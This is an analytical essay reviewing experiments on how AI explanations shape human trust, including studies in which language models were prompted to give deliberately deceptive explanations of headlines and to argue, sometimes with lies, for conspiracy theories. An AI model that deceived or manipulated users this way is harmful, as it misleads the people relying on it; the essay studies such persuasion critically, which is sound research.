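Unexplained advice can be more persuasive than explained advice, even to someone who feels no awe of it. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of a person who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. The model separates two sources of disagreement between a person and an AI. They may have an attention difference, where the AI has detected something the person missed, or a comprehension difference, where they interpret the same observations differently.

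Their main example is a doctor who reads a medical scan. In a simple version, an abnormality can appear on the left or on the right of the scan. On one side, which Li and colleagues call critical, an abnormality means that the patient has cancer and a clear image means that she does not. On the other side, an abnormality means nothing. Before looking at the scan, the doctor considers each side equally likely to be the critical one.

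Suppose that 20% of patients have cancer and that a meaningless abnormality is also present in 20%. Neither the doctor nor the AI ever reports an abnormality that isn't there, but each can miss one or pick the wrong side as critical. The figures below are invented, though they satisfy the model's assumptions:

| Skill | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (π): chance of detecting an abnormality that is present | 50% | 90% |
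| Comprehension (p): chance of picking the right side as critical | 80% | 75% |

The doctor sees an abnormality on the right and nothing on the left. She judges that the left side is critical, so she leans towards "no cancer". Four situations could have produced what she saw, and each has a relative weight. The weight of the first, for example, is the chance that the left side is clear (0.8) times the chance that she has picked the wrong side (0.2).

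| Situation | Cancer? | Weight | Chance that the AI's answer is "cancer" | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right is critical, left is clear | Yes | 0.16 | 0.675 | 0.108 |
| Right is critical, she missed an abnormality on the left | Yes | 0.02 | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| Left is critical and clear | No | 0.64 | 0.225 | 0.144 |
| Left is critical, she missed an abnormality there | Yes | 0.08 | 0.900 | 0.072 |

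Before she consults the AI, the chance of cancer is 0.26 / 0.90, or 29%. The AI then answers "cancer". Her next step depends on how much of the basis for that answer she can see.

If the AI shows the doctor an abnormality on the left that she missed, both sides have abnormalities. One side must be critical, so the patient certainly has cancer and the doctor changes her mind. If the AI instead shows that it detected only the abnormality on the right and treats that side as critical, the doctor learns that they disagree only about interpretation, at which she is slightly better than the AI. The chance of cancer rises to 44%, still below half, so she keeps her diagnosis of "no cancer".

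Now suppose the AI gives no basis at all. Adding up the last column puts the chance of cancer at (0.108 + 0.018 + 0.072) / 0.342, or 58%, so she switches to "cancer". She reasons that there is about a 25% chance that the AI detected something she missed, in which case cancer is certain, and a 75% chance that it only interprets the scan differently, in which case the chance of cancer is 44%. The average is 58%. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect. She switches even though the AI's explanation would probably not have persuaded her, because there is a large enough chance that it would have.

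The effect depends on how good the doctor thinks she is at spotting abnormalities. If she detected 90% of them, as the AI does, she would think it unlikely that she had missed one. The bare answer "cancer" would then raise the chance of cancer to only 47%, and she would not switch. In the model, an answer with hidden reasons is therefore most persuasive to people who know that they overlook things.

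The doctor is easier to persuade when she cannot see the AI's basis, but she is also less accurate. In the situation above, she would be right 67.5% of the time if she could see it, because she would accept the answers that came from a missed abnormality and reject the others. Without it, she accepts them all and is right 58% of the time. Extra information cannot make decisions worse on average for a rational person who wants only to be right and has a fixed set of evidence, since she can ignore it.

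Li and colleagues find that hiding the reasons for an AI's advice can improve decisions when doctors have other motives or options. One such motive is reputation. Skilled doctors tend to trust their own interpretation, so less skilled doctors may reject good advice to look skilled. If the AI's reasons are hidden, skilled doctors become more willing to follow it, and following it stops being a sign of weakness. Hiding the reasons can also lead a doctor to order another test, because she cannot settle a disagreement with the AI by inspecting its evidence.

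In this model, an empty reason such as "because the algorithm calculated it" would leave the doctor as willing as before to suppose that the AI had detected something, whereas a specific reason might reveal that it hadn't. The model may therefore help explain why a vague justification sometimes does better than a detailed one, although Li and colleagues did not test it on people.

Her willingness to be persuaded is also reasonable only because the model assumes she knows that the AI detects 90% of abnormalities and picks the right side 75% of the time. A person who imagines that a chatbot has noticed something, without knowing how often it does, is making the same inference with invented numbers.

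### The case for track records

If the user does know how good a system is, there is a strong case for following its advice even when it gives no reason. Suppose the traveller looking for a hotel knows that 70% of the chatbot's recommendations are good, while only 50% of the hotels she picks herself are. She should take the recommendation even if the chatbot doesn't explain it.

Medicine works this way more often than patients may realise. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain, because they had evidence that both drugs worked. London argued that medical AI should likewise be backed by evidence of its accuracy, and that insisting on explanations could harm patients if it meant choosing a less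 accurate system.

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave this position a philosophical basis in reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. They applied a version for computer systems, computational reliabilism, to medical AI. They argued that doctors can have good grounds to trust an opaque system's results if there is enough evidence that it is reliable. That evidence includes tests of the software, checks that its results hold up when conditions change, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts in the field.

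In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that researchers stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations of opaque systems. Many such explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. They argue that if the second model matched the first completely, there would be no opaque system left to explain, and if it doesn't match, it may mislead. They propose instead that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify its performance. They call this verification, but unlike the kind Fok and Weld describe, it tests the system over many answers, so that the user can rely on it without checking each one.

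The case for track records is a good answer to anyone who thinks that following unexplained advice is always a failure of reasoning. A company also gains less from a convincing story when its product is judged on results. But the argument justifies following an adviser only when the user, or someone she has reason to trust, knows the adviser's record on the kind of question she is asking.

### A record on this kind of question

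The participants in the film and trick-question experiments lacked this knowledge. Many had probably found chatbots helpful before, but that track record was of little use in judging an answer about the colour of a cartoon turtle, or a chatbot with hidden instructions to be wrong. The three leading chatbots that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right about the other films, but anyone who trusted them for that reason would have been misled about Monica's car.

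A legend about the oracle at Delphi illustrates the same problem. Language Log's *The age of Socratic AI"?* retells how Croesus, the king of Lydia, sent messengers to seven oracles to ask what he was doing at that moment. Delphi correctly answered that he was making a stew of lamb and tortoise, and Croesus favoured it from then on. The test was sensible, because he knew the answer and the oracle could hardly guess it. In Herodotus's version, he later asked Delphi whether he should go to war with Persia, and it replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. Delphi's success at describing one distant event was poor evidence that it could give good military advice, and its prophecy was vague enough to be correct whichever side lost.

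Personal experience is also a weaker record than it seems. A system that is right three-quarters of the time will give ten right answers in a row about 6% of the time, so a user with a short run of good results can overestimate it. She also may not learn about its mistakes. The traveller finds out whether the Harbour was pleasant, but not whether the hotel next door would have been better. The people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment got no feedback, and their confidence hardly reflected how many wrong answers they had received.

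A patient can rely on aspirin's track record without compiling it herself, because other people have tested the drug at a known dose for a particular complaint, and the packet lists its uses. A general chatbot answers questions about headaches, hotels and pensions in the same fluent style, though its accuracy may differ greatly between them. A user without separate accuracy figures for each subject has to judge the answers by how sure or friendly the chatbot sounds.

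For some questions, nobody can measure how often a system is right. Experts can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but no later result could show whether Ask Delphi's answer about lying to spare someone's feelings was right. Researchers can measure how often people agree with a system's moral answers, but that doesn't show whether those people are right. A user with a moral question therefore has to judge the system's reasons for themselves.

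## Exam answers that users cannot check: reasoning traces and arguments for and against

Experts can confirm the answer to an exam problem, but someone who cannot solve it has little to judge the answer by except the reasons that come with it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in this position. Unlike the film and trick-question experiments, their study compared participants who saw only an AI's answers with participants who saw answers with reasons.

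The problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry sections of JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. They had been answered by DeepSeek R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes a reasoning trace anyone can read before its final answer. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't reflect R1's accuracy. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

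There were five groups of 25 people. All of them saw the problem and R1's answer, and four groups also saw one of these:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini
- an argument that the answer was correct
- arguments that it was correct and that it was incorrect, side by side

Another DeepSeek model, V3, wrote the arguments. For the one-sided version, the researchers gave it the problem and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. V3 did not see R1's trace, so its arguments were post-hoc explanations.

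### Why the problems had to be too hard

Palod and colleagues recruited people who had finished high school and knew the basics of the three subjects, but who had probably not learned enough to solve problems at this level. People who could solve the problems could have compared the AI's answer with their own and ignored the explanation, so the experiment would have found little difference between good and bad explanations. People with no background would have been equally unsuitable because they would not have understood any of the explanations.

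One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. Its trace relies on x² cos x being an even function, meaning it has the same value at x and −x. A school leaver might confirm that step without seeing how it leads to the answer. So the participants mostly could not verify the answer, but they could still check some of the reasons, and they might have distrusted an answer after spotting a bad step in its trace.

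A few participants could do more than that. Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. In the group that saw only answers, people who claimed to know the solution judged 80.0% of the answers correctly. For the other two responses, the figures were 47.4% and 46.7%, about the same as guessing. Only the effort involved stopped participants from looking problems up, but those scores suggest that few did.

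### More right answers accepted, but few more wrong ones

The paper reports the share of right answers that each group accepted and each group's accuracy, meaning the share of all its judgements that were correct. The share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from these figures. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. People who saw traces accepted 76.0% of the right answers and were 60.4% accurate, so they must have rejected 44.8% of the wrong answers and accepted 55.2%.

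| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Gap in points (derived) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | about 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | about 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | about 52% | 12 | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | about 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | about 47% | 21 | 60.4% |

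(Another table in the paper prints both acceptance rates directly. Its figures differ from these by up to a point and a half, probably because it includes a few more participants.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. In their view, only the two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

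Their figures don't fit this conclusion well. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, while one-sided arguments raised them by 14 and 5 points. A purely persuasive explanation should raise the two rates by more similar amounts, as the extra information in Mishra's used-car experiment did (about 10 and 8 points). Traces also matched two-sided arguments in accuracy and in the gap between the two rates. Even the summaries did slightly better than no explanation on both measures, although the paper describes the two-sided arguments as the only explanations that did.

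The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided arguments, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided arguments. Trace readers accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but they also accepted many more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which says that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust.

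In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only answers did badly because they knew too little to tell which were right. That is plausible, but the people who read the traces came from the same pool and did better. If lack of knowledge explains the first group's results, the second group must have learned something from the traces.

The experiment is too small to establish that reasoning traces help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If every judgement is treated as independent, the 15-point rise in the share of right answers accepted has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is probably real. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widened by 13 points, with a standard error of about 10, so that change could easily be chance. The gap widened by the same amount with two-sided arguments, and that could easily be chance too.

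Palod and colleagues also ran regressions that allowed for differences between people and between problems. These compared every other group with the two-sided group and never compared traces or one-sided arguments with the answer alone, which is the comparison that their claim needs. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgements reached the usual threshold for significance:

- People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly than people who saw two-sided arguments (p = 0.032).
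- When the answer was wrong, people who saw a one-sided argument had 1.73 times the odds of accepting it (p = 0.017).

Both results are fragile because simpler comparisons of the same groups could not rule out zero difference. The regressions also found no difference in accuracy between traces and two-sided arguments (p = 0.933). When the answer was wrong, the odds of accepting it were 1.40 times as high for people who read traces as for those who read two-sided arguments, and 1.39 times as high for people who saw no explanation.

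The best-supported part of the claim is that one-sided arguments made people more willing to accept answers, and led them to accept more wrong answers than two-sided arguments did. The evidence doesn't support saying that reasoning traces are uninformative or that only two-sided arguments help.

The results for people with different levels of familiarity don't support the stronger claim either. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time were most accurate with two-sided arguments, at 64.0% against 61.7% with traces. People who could not solve it at all were slightly more accurate with traces, at 58.9% against 56.7%, and their false trust was also lowest with traces. These differences are small, and dividing each group by familiarity leaves few judgements to compare.

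### Explanations that people found helpful

After each judgement, everyone who had seen an explanation rated whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time, the two-sided arguments 72.4%, the summaries 64.0% and the traces 56.5%. V3 had written the one-sided arguments without any information about how R1 worked, so people gave the most credit to text that could have described R1's route to the answer only by luck. Traces came last, though R1 had at least written them before its answers. (Whether a trace reflects what the model actually computed is a separate question.)

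A feeling of being helped would still be useful if people had it more often when the answer was right. The paper reports enough percentages to reconstruct the underlying counts, which give these rates:

| Explanation | Found helpful when the answer was right | Found helpful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 84% | 82% |
| Arguments for and against | 76% | 69% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% |
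| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% |

For one-sided arguments, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly one, so people's feeling that such an argument had helped them understand was practically no evidence that the answer was right. For reasoning traces, the ratio is about 1.2, which makes the feeling slightly better evidence, but still weak.

When readers found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, so they barely told right from wrong. They did so much better when they found the trace unhelpful, accepting 20 of 38 right answers and only 11 of 49 wrong ones. The pattern for two-sided arguments was the opposite. People who found them helpful accepted 53 of 73 right answers and 30 of 66 wrong ones, while people who found them unhelpful accepted about half of each.

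One possible explanation is that readers take a muddled trace as a sign that the answer may be wrong. R1's traces contain false starts and second thoughts, such as "But wait", and a model may produce more of these when it has trouble with a question. In *ReTrace* (2025), a test of software for visualising traces, some participants reported more doubt after reading repeated self-checks and hesitations. Summaries leave out most of this material, which might be why they did less well than full traces, if the difference is real. But people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

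*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar result for people who read chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Readers who agreed and were more trusting caught fewer errors. Some assumed a missing step was too obvious to mention, so they didn't ask whether it was justified.

People can sometimes use traces. In *ReTrace*, the questions were easy and participants could readily check the answers. Those who read raw traces judged 17 of 18 answers correctly, as many as with the better of the two visualisations. The comparison is rough because there were so few judgements, but it suggests that the difficulty of the exam problems caused more trouble than the format of the explanation.

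### Longer explanations and higher confidence

An experiment on length provides stronger evidence that explanations can persuade without informing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Each person saw 40 answers. Two of the three groups saw multiple-choice questions on subjects from school physics to professional-level topics, and the third saw trivia questions. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

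Every answer included a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some answers gave no explanation, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median length of nine words. Others added a short explanation (24 to 34 words in total, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words). The researchers varied length and stated certainty independently, so they could measure the effect of each.

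People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The evidence for both differences was strong. The Bayes factor for long versus short explanations was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the results favoured no difference between the two by about four to one.

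Both figures are low partly because the stated certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was right, which added noise to people's ratings. In a separate experiment, other participants read the models' default explanations, and their AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities had much higher AUCs, between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from the explanations.

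Explanations seemed to help Palod's participants but not the multiple-choice groups, and the reason is unclear. Length alone can't account for Palod's results, because the summaries and the one-sided arguments had the same 250-word limit, yet only the arguments raised acceptance much. Background knowledge may matter more, since Palod's participants had studied the subjects, whereas most people in the multiple-choice groups knew little about the questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. But people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were not detectably better at spotting the model's mistakes, so the role of background knowledge remains a guess.

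### How an objection can help someone who cannot solve the problem

A model that has to defend an answer can nearly always produce a respectable defence, as it did for both answers to the question about David Silva's throw-in. A good defence is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. An argument against the answer may be more useful for judging it, because there may be no good objection to a right answer.

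For example, V3's argument for the answer to the integral works through the calculation. Its argument against the answer identifies no mistake in the solution and only lists mistakes that somebody could have made: the answer would be wrong if one "incorrectly assumes f(x) is odd", and forgetting a factor of a half would give a value that isn't among the options. A reader who can't integrate may still notice that every objection is hypothetical. If R1 had used the wrong sign, a good objection could have pointed to the line where it happened, and checking one line takes less skill than solving the whole problem.

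Sometimes a reader can reject the weaker argument without knowing the subject, because its evidence does not support its conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT argued for and against factual claims, including the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. In its argument against, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been there. It also put the number of known moons at 14 and treated this as evidence against there being more than 13.

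The benefit of showing readers an objection depends on how often they find it convincing when the answer is right and when it is wrong. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and a reader finds the objection convincing for 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. After a convincing objection, the chance that the answer is right falls from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60), or 33%. After an unconvincing objection, the chance rises to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.40), or 64%. If the model could write equally convincing objections to right and wrong answers, the reader would learn nothing from them and might become more suspicious of all the answers.

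With two-sided arguments, Palod's participants accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as with no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

### When arguments on both sides fail

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with two-sided arguments written by people. Fourteen writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either a right or a wrong answer to questions about them, supporting their arguments with quotations. They earned a bonus whenever they persuaded a judge. The 194 judges, who had not read the stories, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They were most accurate when they could see the story and the quotations from both sides, and adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy.

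Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because the writers worked alone and could not rebut each other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by adding a round of counter-arguments, but judges performed about the same either way. The stories may have suited skilled advocates better than the exam problems did. Whether a character is humble is partly a matter of interpretation, so a writer can make a good case for the wrong answer, and a judge in a hurry can't find the passage that would undermine it.

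Si and colleagues also found that two-sided arguments had limits. Their 80 participants judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and participants with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read one-sided explanations from ChatGPT were right 74% of the time, about the same as the 73% for those who read Wikipedia passages, but the explanations took one minute per claim and the passages took two and a half. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people with the passages. Showing arguments for and against reduced this overreliance, but overall accuracy was no better than with the passages alone. When a fact is written down somewhere, readers can use the source to find a flaw in the model's answer instead of relying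 on the model to point it out.

The quality of an objection also depends on the model that writes it. If V3 failed to find R1's mistake, it would have had to invent an objection, and a wrong answer might then have looked as sound as a right one. Because both models come from the same company, they may well miss some of the same mistakes. People who already know the answer may not need the objections. Among participants who claimed to know the solution immediately, those who saw two-sided arguments judged 61.5% of answers correctly, compared with 80.0% for those who saw only the answer. The groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance, but a list of possible mistakes could plausibly make someone doubt a correct solution.

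The value of two-sided arguments also depends on how often the system is right. Traces and two-sided arguments tied in Palod's experiment because exactly half of the answers were wrong. If only 20% of the answers had been right, and people had kept the same acceptance rates, accuracy would have been 56% with two-sided arguments and 51% with traces. If 90% had been right, accuracy would have been 73% with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments, because people who saw objections rejected more of the right answers. Someone who accepted every answer without reading any explanation would then have been right 90% of the time.

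## Deliberately misleading explanations of true and false claims

In Palod's experiment, V3 argued for exam answers without any information about whether the answers were right. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had a language model argue for labels that the researchers knew were wrong. They preregistered the experiment, recording their analysis plan in advance.

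The 589 participants each judged 20 news headlines. They rated each one on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from an AI, and could then move the slider. The AI gave 289 participants only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and gave the other 300 a label with an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive, labeling a true headline false or a false one true, but participants learned this only at the end.

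GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it examples from a fact-checking database and had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline. They favoured explanations that were close in meaning to the headline and not repetitive, then checked the facts and logic themselves. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ detectably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

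One false headline announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care. The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

In a preprint of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), the researchers reported 1,192 participants. The published version does not explain the smaller number, but its appendix still lists another 610 people, who judged trivia statements instead of headlines. Leaving them out accounts for the difference. (The two groups add up to 1,199, and the preprint gives both totals.)

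### Labels did most of the damage

The coefficients in the published regression give these average final ratings:

| Headline | AI's label | Label alone | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "False" | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | "True" | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | "True" | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | "False" | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Calling a false headline true raised its average rating by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.25. Calling a true headline false lowered its rating by 1.01 points, and an explanation took off another 0.25. (Danry and colleagues quote larger effects for true headlines, 1.72 and 0.72, but those are interaction terms, which measure how far an effect on true headlines differs from the same effect on false ones.)

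A quarter of a point is small, but it was enough to reverse the order of the ratings. People who saw only wrong labels still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, while those who also read deceptive explanations rated the false ones higher.

Honest explanations widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, while deceptive ones narrowed it by 0.50. If people kept responding this way, the AI would have to be right more than about 69% of the time for explanations to improve their judgement on balance.

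Explanations made less difference to ratings of trivia. A wrong label alone raised the average rating of false statements from 2.29 to 3.48 and lowered that of true ones from 3.81 to 2.43. Adding a deceptive explanation had no statistically detectable further effect, perhaps because people had so little other information that they relied on the label. The trivia results may also contain errors. The preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, but flight recorders are orange. The deceptive explanation it gives for this statement is that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash.

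### Were false reasons more persuasive than honest ones?

The paper's title claims that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. The evidence is how far people moved the slider, in either direction, after reading an explanation. They moved it further after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false headlines. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison.

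Measuring how far people's ratings move favours deceptive explanations. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 on a five-point scale can move down by only one point if an honest explanation convinces her, but up by three if a deceptive one does. Most people were probably leaning the right way before they saw the feedback, so honest explanations would mostly have confirmed what they thought and given them little reason to change their ratings. The larger changes after deceptive explanations therefore don't show that those explanations were better arguments.

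### Reasons that do not support the claim

The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. A valid explanation, if true, would guarantee that the label is right.

An AI might call the invented headline "Hotel chain buys Port Ellery lighthouse" true "because the lighthouse dates from 1871 and the chain owns several historic buildings". A reader who has never heard of Port Ellery can notice that, even if both statements are accurate, neither shows that anybody sold the lighthouse. If the AI had written "because the chain completed its purchase of the lighthouse on Tuesday", the reason would support the headline, and the reader would have to check another source to find out whether the purchase happened.

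A deceptive explanation for a wrong label must contain a false statement or a gap in its logic, because true statements and valid logic would make the label right. A reader with no other information can detect only the gap in logic.

Readers seemed to notice gaps in explanations of false headlines. They rated these headlines at 2.58 on average when the deceptive explanation was valid and 2.35 when it was invalid (p = 0.02 for the interaction). A wrong label alone produced about the same rating as an invalid explanation. But when the AI called a true headline false, invalid explanations worked as well as valid ones (2.46 and 2.48). Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a logical argument to believe something false. People may need less of an argument to start doubting something true.

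This result has two problems. The researchers say the analysis covers only people who saw explanations, but that can't be right, because 2.58 and 2.35 are both below that group's overall average of 2.64. Their table lists all 11,780 ratings, so it seems to include people who saw only labels. Second, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid reasons belonged to different headlines, some of which may have been harder to believe.

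Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but they did not test such teaching. Their participants took a three-question reasoning test with problems like the bat-and-ball problem, and scores made no significant difference to how wrong labels affected them, with or without explanations.

Distrust of the AI offered some protection. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher rated false headlines about a third of a point higher after a wrong label, and adding an explanation hardly changed this difference. However, participants answered the trust questions at the end, so some may have reported more trust because the AI had already persuaded them.

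Participants also rated their own knowledge of each topic. When the AI gave only a wrong label, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge rated false headlines 0.16 points lower. With a deceptive explanation, the difference was 0.05 points. The explanation removed most of their small advantage but did not leave them worse off than everyone else. The researchers suggest that people who think they know a lot may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations, which is a stronger claim than their regression supports.

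### Accurate facts attached to random predictions

An explanation can also mislead even when every statement about the case is accurate. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) showed 162 people predictions from SAL3, supposedly a machine-learning system. Each person judged eight cases from two of three datasets, which covered stroke risk, rain in Australia and the safety of drinking water. SAL3's predictions were random, and the researchers chose cases so that half of the predictions were correct.

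Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation. One explanation stated that a woman had a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values did too. The percentage came from real records, but SAL3 had not used those records. If fewer than 60% of similar cases matched the prediction, the software left out the percentage, which would have made people doubt the prediction, and listed values that would have to be different for the prediction to change.

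When people's first answer differed from SAL3's, those who saw an explanation had 2.18 times the odds of switching (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). They were also more confident in their final answers and more likely to say that they trusted the system. The estimated rate of switching rose from under 25% to over 50% among people who were fairly confident in their first answer, but only from about 10% to 14% among those who were fully confident. However, the experiment was too small to show that the effect depended on confidence.

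Sadeghi and colleagues did not report whether people switched more often to right predictions than to wrong ones. The explanations for four of the six right predictions included a percentage, compared with two of the six wrong ones, so a percentage had a likelihood ratio of two in favor of the prediction being right. Participants had no way of knowing that predictions without a percentage were more likely to be wrong.

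Both experiments found that a misleading explanation could persuade people more than the system's answer alone, but not always. When Danry's system labeled trivia wrongly, adding an explanation did not make the label detectably more persuasive. In Spillner's Eurovision experiment, where the AI was also right half the time, bogus explanations did not make people switch more often. The lower end of Sadeghi's confidence interval is also close to no effect, so the results may conflict less than they appear to.

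### What freedom to lie adds

A dishonest adviser can choose reasons for their effect, using any true statement an honest adviser could use and inventing others. If readers don't notice the lies, the dishonest adviser's best case for a given conclusion should be at least as persuasive as the honest adviser's. But the two usually defend different conclusions, and there tends to be more good evidence for a true one. Danry's experiment provides little evidence on whether lying gives an adviser an advantage, because the researchers selected explanations for relevance and clarity, not persuasiveness.

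*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

When the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, its arguments for a theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and its arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.9. Neither side had a clear advantage on average. In an earlier experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

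The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but its case for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of those conversations, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as before. Being free to lie therefore helped the chatbot argue for the theories, which were mostly false, but made little difference when it argued against them.

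Much of the remaining effect came from true statements that gave a false impression. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 11.5 points when the model could lie and by 5.1 when it had to be accurate. Arguments like these have the kind of gap that Danry's readers seemed to notice, but a gap may be easier to spot in a one-sentence explanation than in a conversation with about 35 claims.

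The number of claims a chatbot makes may affect how persuasive it is more than whether those claims are false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots that tried to change their opinions. Telling a chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

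The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. This doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones, because a model that makes more claims may also make more mistakes. Costello's last experiment, which used newer models, also gives no sign that more lying means more persuasion. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41% of its claims false, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false. Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against the theory, and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

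*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had an incentive to persuade quiz-takers. Claude raised quiz-takers' accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones.

As in Danry's experiment, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, but Costello and colleagues found that this was true whether the chatbot argued for or against a theory. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and gave them a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this left belief in the theory 5.8 points lower than before participants had spoken to any chatbot. Outside an experiment, someone would have to notice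 that the claims were false before they could be corrected.

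## Reasons that leave out the real cause: sponsored products and planted hints

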